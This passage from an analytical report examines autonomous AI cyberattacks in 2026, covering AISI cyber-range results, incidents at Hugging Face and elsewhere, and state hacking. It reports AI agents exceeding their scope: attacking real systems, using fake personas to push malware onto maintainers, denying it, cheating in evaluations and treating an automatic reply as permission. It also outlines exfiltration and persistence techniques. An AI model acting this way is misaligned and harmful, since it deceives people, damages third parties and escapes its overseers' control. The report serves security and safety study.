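Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, because only the latest of the three models in its July report stopped when it found that its target was real. The evidence is thin because each model had a different task, and the one that stopped had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one of them. Gemini's restraint is also hard to compare, since the only account of it comes from Google.

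AISI's incident was different because its agents were meant to have internet access to download tools. AISI had seven models attack two practice networks, in 122 runs altogether. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the totals are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves.

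That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of its task. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to the project's maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. Willison shows from AISI's technical paper that the agent then planned a delay, so that the two replies would not look coordinated, and posted a supposedly independent review from another fake account. A maintainer rejected the code.

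AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some of the instructions had wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, a problem that also led OpenAI's agents to cheat. But AISI's agents misbehaved even in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI noticed the misbehaviour only when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then shut down every run within an hour.

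There were fewer independent failures than incidents. Irregular was involved in Anthropic's three July cases, Meta's case and Google's three. It was also responsible for a test in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website because the fictional target had the same name. That test is so similar to the Opus 4.7 incident that they may have been the same exercise. The cases are also weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic says the safeguards in its public products would have blocked what Claude did.

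The public record is also incomplete. Google knew about its three cases in July but did not disclose them until the Wall Street Journal asked, explaining that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told the BBC that it would publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*. Victims may not know about the breaches either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems.

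Outsiders found some of the other cases. In September, three independent researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites for OpenAI's agents and found that they had edited pages, sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, and tried but failed to exploit a note-taking tool.

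The New York Times reported that month that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, through the US State Department's website. The agents filled in a public form and did not break into the site. Some of OpenAI's other incidents were more serious, including a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### A company against a rival

No developer deliberately used its AI to attack a competitor in any of these incidents. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because most of the accidents became public when a company searched its own records and reported what it found. A company that had broken the law on purpose would have a strong reason not to report it.

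A developer could be tempted to steal a rival's secrets. A large company would struggle to sell a product based on stolen model weights without somebody recognising them, but unpublished training methods would be easier to use discreetly. Researchers at different companies often arrive at the same idea, so a thief could claim to have developed a stolen method independently.

An attacker might also want to delay a rival. Destroying or quietly corrupting the rival's training run might gain the attacker weeks in a close race. But good backups would limit the damage, and the attacker would take all the legal risk while every other competitor shared the benefit.

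Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the hackers were using its service. A frontier developer that attacked with its own model could remove the safeguards, and no outside supplier could notice the misuse.

The law is a strong deterrent, especially for the people who would have to give the order. In the United States, breaking into a computer and stealing trade secrets are federal crimes, and individuals can go to prison for them. A company would also lose the trust of customers who give it their data.

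An attacker would run a real risk of being discovered. Few companies have models capable of such an attack, so the victim would start with a short list of suspects, as Hugging Face did. Agents also leave a written record of their reasoning, and any employee who knew about the attack could later report it.

Developers have easier ways to learn about their rivals than hacking them. They can read published research, study open-weight models, test competing products and hire people who built them. A new employee can't legally bring a former employer's secrets, but can bring general skill and experience, which may be worth more than a stolen file. So for a company's leaders, the likely gain from hacking a rival looks small compared with the risk. An ambitious employee with access to an unrestricted model might judge the risk differently.

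After the accidents of 2026, a company could more easily excuse a deliberate attack by claiming that its agent had strayed during a test. The agent's instructions would show whether that was true, but the company would hold them, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face case.

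## How well do AI systems attack in controlled tests?

Real break-ins are an unreliable measure of how well AI systems can attack, because victims have different defences and many failed attempts go unnoticed. In a controlled test, researchers can give several models the same target and count the failures too. AISI has published many results from such tests on models from several companies.

### The Last Ones

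AISI at first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles much like the tasks in ExploitGym. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these puzzles are unrealistic and fairly simple, and that they poorly represent the monitoring a real attacker has to avoid. AISI therefore began to use cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines that an attacker can break into without harming anyone. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the American security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI as crediting the company with designing and building the ranges.

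The Last Ones, a cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI counts how many steps a model completes in each attempt and how many attempts reach the end. It also records how many tokens the model uses, because models usually get further when they can work for longer. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. With a larger token budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

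In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised GPT-5.5's result to 3 of 10 and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

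Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three times or fewer in about one of every six sets of ten, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that Mythos Preview had improved.

In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network and nobody tries to stop it. Finishing The Last Ones shows that a model can complete a long attack, but the attack would be harder if the attacker first had to break in and then avoid a security team.

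### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy's defences. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route to the target.

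| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Access to the network | A machine with network access but no login details |
| Route to the goal | Planted weaknesses | No planted route |
| Automatic defences | Few or none | Protection software, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators |
| Security staff | None | None |
| Goal | Control of the whole network | The scrambled form of the research administrator's password |
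| Best result | 6 of 10 attempts (newer Mythos Preview) | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Source | AISI | Help Net Security |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that a twelfth stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

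AISI told the models what to get but not how to get it. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of work in its earlier ranges.

The models had some unintended help. A misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This spared them much of the work of getting in, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it worked poorly on simulated machines, and turning it off may have made passwords easier to steal. The software lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.

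The lack of security staff is a more serious limitation. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, which could have given an alert team time to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as warning that the results do not show that AI could evade a capable team or prove that it can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

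However, Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations on their own. Zero Energy was small, with no real users to deceive and no forgotten old machines to exploit. It also had no cloud services, which were important in the Hugging Face break-in. These omissions make the range less realistic, but not all of them make it easier to attack.

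### Cheating

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task to take a shortcut to the goal. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed some cases.

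The models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines other than their target, and probing the testing software for answers. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends heavily on how each company trains its models.

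AISI's staff read the records of its published capability tests by hand, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated the results, but they can't rule out cheating they missed. The models' own accounts are not a reliable check, since models that cheated described it as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. AISI turned off internet access for Zero Energy, so the models could not look up solutions online.

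If a model gets an answer by breaking into the testing software, its score can be meaningless because it hasn't shown that it can solve the task. But this cheating doesn't make the model less dangerous, since the break-in shows that it can hack the testing software.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI tracks progress using a "cyber time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 80%. Length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. For example, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in AISI's collection.

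These tasks are smaller than the ranges, and each tests a skill such as analysing a compiled program or exploiting a flaw in a website. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It calculates each model's horizon from its success rates on tasks of different lengths, then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles.

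In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling each year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon becomes nearly six times as long in a year.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they began a faster trend or were an isolated jump. It also cannot measure exactly how far ahead they were, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

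That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable across models but makes every model look weaker than it would with more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. The limit may also make progress look slower than it is, since recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI has warned that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

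AISI's estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months since 2024 from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals. These estimates are similar enough to support the general pace, but all three depend on human completion times, which vary between experts.

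*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) argues that the models of spring 2026 were not a sudden leap. Meserole presented this argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June as director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best models would score 87% a year later on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos later scored 93%. He also listed software flaws that AI had found earlier, including one in a widely used database program in 2024, then 15 found by researchers at Berkeley and about 20 by Google in 2025.

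This evidence does not settle whether the latest models improved faster than earlier ones. SWE-bench Verified does not test hacking, and scores already close to 100% leave little room to show a leap. The discoveries came from different teams using different methods, so their numbers do not form a trend. AISI's results are more relevant, although its trend is based on only a few models. Meserole's main point, that officials should have expected these abilities, could be right even if progress did speed up.

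Steady improvement can also produce sudden jumps in success, because one failure can end a long attack. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps without retrying any, with the same independent chance of success at each. It would finish about 3% of its attacks at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 52% at 98%. Real agents can retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest how one model could fail a range every time while a somewhat better one regularly succeeds. Even so, AISI, which follows these trends closely, did not expect a model to complete Zero Energy in 2026.

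### OpenAI's Critical level

"Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level after the model attacked two kinds of well-protected software. Astra combined flaws in a web browser so that just opening a file let the model run commands on the computer. Browsers are designed to confine web pages in a sandbox to prevent this. Astra also combined several flaws it found in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control of the machine.

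OpenAI made this judgement about its own model, but AISI's later results on Zero Energy support it. AISI gave Astra a goal and a hardened network. Apart from the router mistake, that setup is close to the second part of OpenAI's definition.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular also ran the test environments behind several of the accidents of 2026. Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category, so Astra's Critical rating does not mean it can break into every system.

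### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra have to prevent unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. AISI tested Astra for unauthorised actions before its release and published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, although the attack was outside the scope of the task. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

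The whole test was simulated. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block hacking, but the model's instructions still limited what it could attack. Astra invented people to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security warnings, and delivered malicious code to public software projects. Mythos 5 had behaved in much the same way towards real people in AISI's July tests.

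AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

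Astra's higher rate may partly reflect greater skill, since the figure counts only completed attacks and a weaker model might try but fail. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in forbidden activity more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main weakness of the test. A model that realises this might attack because it thinks no real person will suffer, or behave better because it suspects that researchers are watching. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

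Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often. In one flagged case, it used a service's credentials to read private messages. A model can therefore break fewer rules overall and still be more likely to launch an attack during a hacking test.

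### Who can use these abilities

AISI's results show what Astra can do without its safeguards, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could do with it. They are a better guide to what OpenAI's staff, or someone who had stolen the weights, could do. Users of open-weight models, however, can remove the safeguards, because the developer loses control of a model once it has published the weights.

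In test results that AISI published in July 2026, two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models was 6 to 10 months.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since completed The Last Ones. TechInformed reports that it succeeded in one of 10 attempts in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot later published the model's weights. Mythos Preview had first completed the range only about three months before the joint test, but it had succeeded more often than K3. AISI concluded that K3 still trailed the leading American closed models.

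Meserole worries that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes it easier to catch up. The new model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. He does not estimate how much of open-weight models' progress comes from distillation.

GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so if the gap of 4 to 7 months holds, open-weight models could match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. But AISI measured the gap before Astra's release, and Astra may be harder to catch than earlier models. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach the level needed for Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI.

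## Which parts of a state operation can AI systems carry out?

Tests such as Zero Energy measure how well a model can take control of a network. A state's hackers also have to pick a useful target, stay hidden for months or years, and sometimes reach machines that have no outside connection.

### Three state operations

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Reporters have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The plant's control system was air-gapped, meaning it had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the software in, probably on a USB stick. Stuxnet exploited four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Joshua Saxe, a former contractor for America's National Security Agency (NSA) who later worked on AI security at Meta, told ChinaTalk that the attackers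 had tested it on real centrifuges in the Negev desert.

Hackers hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, an operation the US government blames on Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers received the update, but the hackers went further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who have broken into American power, water, transport and communications networks. US agencies believe the group wants to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis or a war.

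| | Stuxnet | SolarWinds | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sabotage | Espionage | Access for later sabotage |
| Time before discovery | Several years, counting early versions | More than a year | At least five years in some networks |
| How it stayed hidden | Showed the plant's operators normal readings | Back door stayed silent for up to two weeks after installation | Mostly used tools already on the victims' machines |
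| Physical access | Needed to cross the air gap | None known | None known |

Outsiders can only guess how many people each operation took. Symantec, a security company that analysed Stuxnet, estimated that five to ten main developers built it, not counting testers and managers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the SolarWinds operation. There is no comparable estimate for Volt Typhoon.

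### Finding flaws and combining them

AI systems can already find unknown software flaws well enough to be useful to a state. OpenAI's agents found several in Artifactory, the JFrog program that ran its package service. OpenAI describes one flaw in which an agent submitted a forged administrator's pass with an invalid signature, and Artifactory sent back a new pass with a valid signature. Saxe considers the latest models better than people at finding such flaws. Stuxnet's makers needed software flaws, but they also had to know which equipment controlled the centrifuges and how to damage it.

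The agents were also good at combining separate weaknesses. In one case, an agent used a stolen key to get data from Hugging Face indirectly. It wrote a small web page that would fetch and display the data, had a public screenshot service open the page, and read the data from the resulting picture. The agent did not have to compromise any of the services involved.

Hugging Face's network made it easier than it should have been for the agents to combine weaknesses. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* explains that each stolen secret gave the agents access to more systems, where they found more secrets. An agent can keep trying loosely protected routes until one works. At least one agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, got stuck where permissions were tighter. It had stolen login details for one of Hugging Face's machines, but the system denied its requests to see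 the rest of the cluster.

The evidence is weaker for networks where security staff respond to attacks. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite a case in which a model "struggled to penetrate a hardened, actively defended environment". Zero Energy was also hardened, but nobody was defending it during the test.

### Working in parallel and at speed

A state would struggle to assign 700 people to a target like Hugging Face and would need months to assemble them, whereas OpenAI's agents assembled themselves within days. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time. For example, some agents set up automatic tripwires to send back clues about the scoring after those agents' runs had ended.

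Such a group wastes a lot of effort. One of the main coordinators reported "too many duplicate efforts", and some agents crashed their own machines while testing new tools. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Most of the actions that Hugging Face recorded were unsuccessful, according to Fortune, but the agents could try new ideas so quickly that this hardly slowed the attack.

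AI systems work faster than human teams, and that speed helps most between the moment an attacker enters a network and the moment somebody responds. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Finishing break-ins in hours would help Volt Typhoon much less, because it may wait years for a crisis.

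### Staying hidden for months

No public evidence shows that an AI system can stay hidden in a well-monitored network for months. The program that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds, while the SolarWinds back door could wait two weeks before first contacting its operators.

The agents tried to hide by encrypting much of their code and sending commands and results through public datasets, where the traffic could pass for normal use of the site. Hugging Face's systems still detected suspicious activity, but noze reports that the alerts were rated too low in severity, so nobody connected them during the attack. A more alert security team could have stopped the attack earlier.

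This is weak evidence of what AI could do if told to be stealthy. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and nobody had asked them to avoid Hugging Face's staff. Saxe told ChinaTalk that models can now carry out every stage of an attack, but not very stealthily, and that this might change within a year.

The agents lasted longest inside OpenAI's own network, where they used the company's package service as a message board for eight weeks. They lasted that long because OpenAI responded slowly, not because they were stealthy. The agents that attacked OpenAI's systems on 19 July used keys that earlier agents had left behind. An attack can therefore continue after each agent's run ends, if later agents find what earlier ones left.

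Long operations also require an attacker to remember what it has done and recover from mistakes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by TechInformed, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. It described agents that lost track of their place in an operation or failed to recover from simple errors. After the events of July, that conclusion no longer holds for attacks that last several days, but it is still unclear whether agents could manage an operation as long as Volt Typhoon's.

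### Air gaps, insiders and hardware

No AI system is publicly known to have crossed an air gap. OpenAI's sandbox was not air-gapped, because it was connected to a package service that could reach the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes a similar weakness in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked web traffic but allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address. Researchers at the security company Check Point hid data in these lookups to send commands into the sandbox and get results out. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026.

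In both cases, a filter failed to block every use of an existing connection. A true air gap has no such connection. A model could write software that copies itself onto a USB stick, as Stuxnet did, but a person would still have to carry the stick inside.

AI can do part of the work of recruiting an insider. In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 used fake personas to pressure a software project's volunteers. A model could also search for employees with money troubles or grievances and write to them. But an insider takes a serious risk, often over a long period, and has to trust whoever is asking. The "recruiters" in the July attack recruited only other agents, and there is no public case of an AI system recruiting a company's employee as a spy.

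This gap matters at AI companies because people there know valuable secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some unpublished methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An intelligence officer might learn such a method without any hacking, for example by talking to a researcher over dinner.

Tampering with hardware requires someone to get hold of it, for example by intercepting a delivery or placing a worker in a factory. No AI system is publicly known to have done this. Mythos 5 couldn't get enough money for a phone number, which is far easier than intercepting a shipment of servers. OpenAI's agents did carry out a software version of this attack. They replaced a trusted package in Artifactory with their own under the same name, so that any machine requesting the package would run their code. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did.

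### Choosing what is worth taking

The SolarWinds hackers could have entered thousands of networks but pursued fewer than one in a hundred of them. This selectivity kept the operation quiet and focused it on victims whose secrets mattered to Russia.

AI is useful for sorting stolen material. Claude ranked stolen files for GTG-1002, although people made the final choice. A US Congressional Research Service report, as summarised by Legis1, lists examining large amounts of stolen data among the tasks that used to require teams of skilled hackers and that agents can now perform.

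AI systems have shown that they can sort stolen data, but deciding what to steal is harder. They have not yet shown that they can set sensible priorities for an operation. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about a check that did not exist. Human spies also act on bad information, but an agency can ask people who know the subject whether a target is worth attacking.

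### Where the July attack falls on RAND's scale

RAND defines its attacker classes partly by how many people are on a team and how long they have, so one way to classify the July attack is to estimate how much work it would have taken humans. The estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions. If one person needed five minutes for each, all of them would take about 1,500 hours, or about nine months of work at 2,000 hours a year.

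Counting the agents' hours gives a much larger figure. About 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face's records cover four and a half days. If all of them had worked without a break throughout that time, they would have put in about 75,000 hours, or nearly 38 work-years.

Estimating the work from the number of agents gives a figure about 50 times as large as estimating it from the number of actions. Each agent averages only 25 actions, or about one every four hours, which helps explain the gap.

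Hugging Face could not see some of the missing work. According to its timeline, which Schneier quotes, the company reconstructed the actions from its own records and from logs it recovered from the hijacked server outside its network. Those sources would not include the agents' reasoning, most of their messages or their experiments inside OpenAI's network, so the count of actions is probably too low.

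The figure of 700 agents is too high as a measure of the work done. The break-in itself began early on 11 July, and a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. If all 700 had worked for the 24 hours before then, they would have worked 16,800 hours, or about eight work-years. Some continued until 13 July, but the agents spent many of their hours waiting or repeating each other's work.

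The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that each action represents five minutes of human work. At 30 minutes each, the 17,600 actions would represent more than four work-years. They would match the hundred work-years of RAND's OC4 team only if each represented more than 11 hours. On any reasonable assumption, then, the amount of work is closer to that of an OC3 team, which has ten professionals for several months.

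Neither calculation measures skill, because a failed password guess counts as one action, and so does the step that reveals an unknown flaw in commercial software. Neither measures stealth, and both can make a clumsy attacker look stronger, because an intruder who waits two weeks and then runs three well-chosen commands would score almost nothing.

RAND's test of resemblance, which is based on what human team could have done the same, also points to OC3. Ten experienced professionals could plausibly have found similar flaws and copied the same code within several months. The previously unknown flaws in Artifactory might justify a higher class for technical skill alone, but Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, which would be a poor result for an OC4 team on a spying mission. The agents might also have achieved far less against a better-defended company.

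### How new was the attack?

OpenAI argues that organisations should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks "require continuous human direction". The best evidence for this is the Hugging Face attack, in which no person chose the target, divided the work or approved any step. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future places the agents at the highest level of autonomy on its own scale, but considers the failure of oversight at OpenAI the greater concern.

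OpenAI is right about attacks that last a few days. Its claim is much less certain for state operations like the three above, since no AI system is known to have run anything similar without people. OpenAI also describes the systems its agents attacked as "hardened", but the agents used credentials that anybody could have found online. The company had missed several warnings, which gave it a reason to stress how new the attacker was. Even so, OpenAI concedes in its report that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

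SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks online threats, puts more weight on that concession, arguing that the agents' speed and autonomy were new but their techniques were not. Other security companies agree about the part of the attack that took place at Hugging Face. Elastic calls it "a conventional intrusion path", and Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* finds nothing novel in the techniques. For instance, the agents ran their first commands by exploiting a type of flaw that programmers have known about for years. They hid code in a dataset's settings, where Hugging Face's software expected only text.

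SANS wrote before OpenAI published its technical report, which described a more skilful attack. The flaws in Artifactory were of familiar types but previously unknown, and finding such flaws takes expertise. Willison called the attack "very sophisticated". SANS also noted that the strongest models solved only about 10 to 20% of the tasks in tests such as ExploitGym. That probably understates what the models can do. In OpenAI's tests, models had produced correct answers to more than three-quarters of ExploitGym's tasks over many attempts, although some of those answers may have come from cheating.

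SANS was also right to ask for independent confirmation, since a company can use a story about its dangerous model as marketing. Hugging Face's timeline and the METR and Redwood investigation have since confirmed the main events.

An attack that uses familiar techniques can still resemble a state's. Volt Typhoon has stayed in American networks for years with tools that were already there. It stands out for its patience and care, which the July agents lacked. The SANS view fits the facts best, except on the new flaws in Artifactory.

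Saxe puts more weight on poor security at the AI companies. He told ChinaTalk that better sandboxes and human monitoring, both well-known measures, would have stopped the accidents of 2026. He compared the security culture around training and testing to that of a graduate students' computer lab, with people working sixty-hour weeks to beat their rivals.

The weeks before the attack largely support Saxe. He was wrong to suggest that nobody was watching, but staff let the test continue after a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, which was hardly better. It counts against him that OpenAI repaired the package service in early July and the agents got out through another unknown flaw within days. Ordinary repairs were not enough, although cutting the tests off from the service, as OpenAI did on 20 July, would have been. Saxe acknowledges that agents isolated in this way cannot download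 software and so cannot practise many realistic tasks.

Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, also calls the incident "a major security failure", but he mainly argues that other models could have done the same. He thinks smaller, cheaper models can match the leading ones if they have better harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and guides its work. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller model to reproduce Mythos's results in finding software flaws. He therefore concludes that attempts to restrict access to capable models are futile.

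The July attack involved more than finding flaws, and nobody has shown publicly that a small model can do the rest. OpenAI's unusually persistent research model powered nearly all the agents in the attack, which suggests that the model mattered, although this may only reflect which agents found the message board. Schneier's argument looks stronger over time, because open-weight models have been only months behind the leading models. He is less convincing when he says the model did not understand the difference between solving the test and stealing the answers, because the agents' reasoning shows that many of them knew the attack was outside their task.

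### What a state gains

A leading state already has spies, long-standing access and time, so how much AI adds depends on whether the state is short of hackers. Saxe told ChinaTalk that he does not know whether the strongest state programmes have this shortage, because small teams often run even large operations. He guesses that a few dozen people carried out Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other American companies. He expects weaker programmes to gain more, since AI agents could do the work of experts who would take a decade to train.

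Even a strong state programme could use the extra labour from AI to attack more targets. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, written after the GTG-1002 campaign, argues that an ordinary model with common hacking tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team. Hugging Face writes that AI reduces the resources needed for a "broad, patient, multi-stage campaign". The July attack is evidence that this is true of broad, multi-stage campaigns, but not yet of patient ones.

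Some researchers expect states to go further. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee et al., 2026) describes future systems that could run whole campaigns autonomously, at the level of today's top criminal groups or state-linked hackers. A Just Security article about this work argues that governments have strong incentives to build such systems, and notes that GTG-1002 risked exposure by using an American company's model. A state can avoid that risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Saxe says that if he were at the NSA, he would be interested in training GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, for this purpose.

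A state could also use people for the steps that AI cannot do. An insider could supply a password or plug in a device, and AI agents could then explore the network much faster than a human team. This might help even on an air-gapped network. Stuxnet's makers could not steer it from outside once it was in the plant, so they had to plan its behaviour in advance. A model running on a computer inside could adapt to what it found. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this, but Saxe thinks that within 12 to 18 months, a model that runs on modest hardware could automate much of the work of hacking a network.

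Using agents also carries a risk for a state, because one easily detected agent could expose access that people had spent years building. A careful state would therefore probably use agents first where discovery does little harm, such as for scouting, writing tools, sorting stolen data and attacking less important targets. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs made a similar prediction about hackers in general, telling Axios that over the next few months they would use agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster, not to try new techniques.

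The agency would also have to decide how much freedom to give its agents. Saxe points out that many operations already wait for a person to decide whether to attack a target, and a large group of agents loses much of its speed if it has to wait too. Dropping this approval would restore the speed, but the agents might then attack a target that nobody chose.

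## What could an attacker steal or damage at an AI company?

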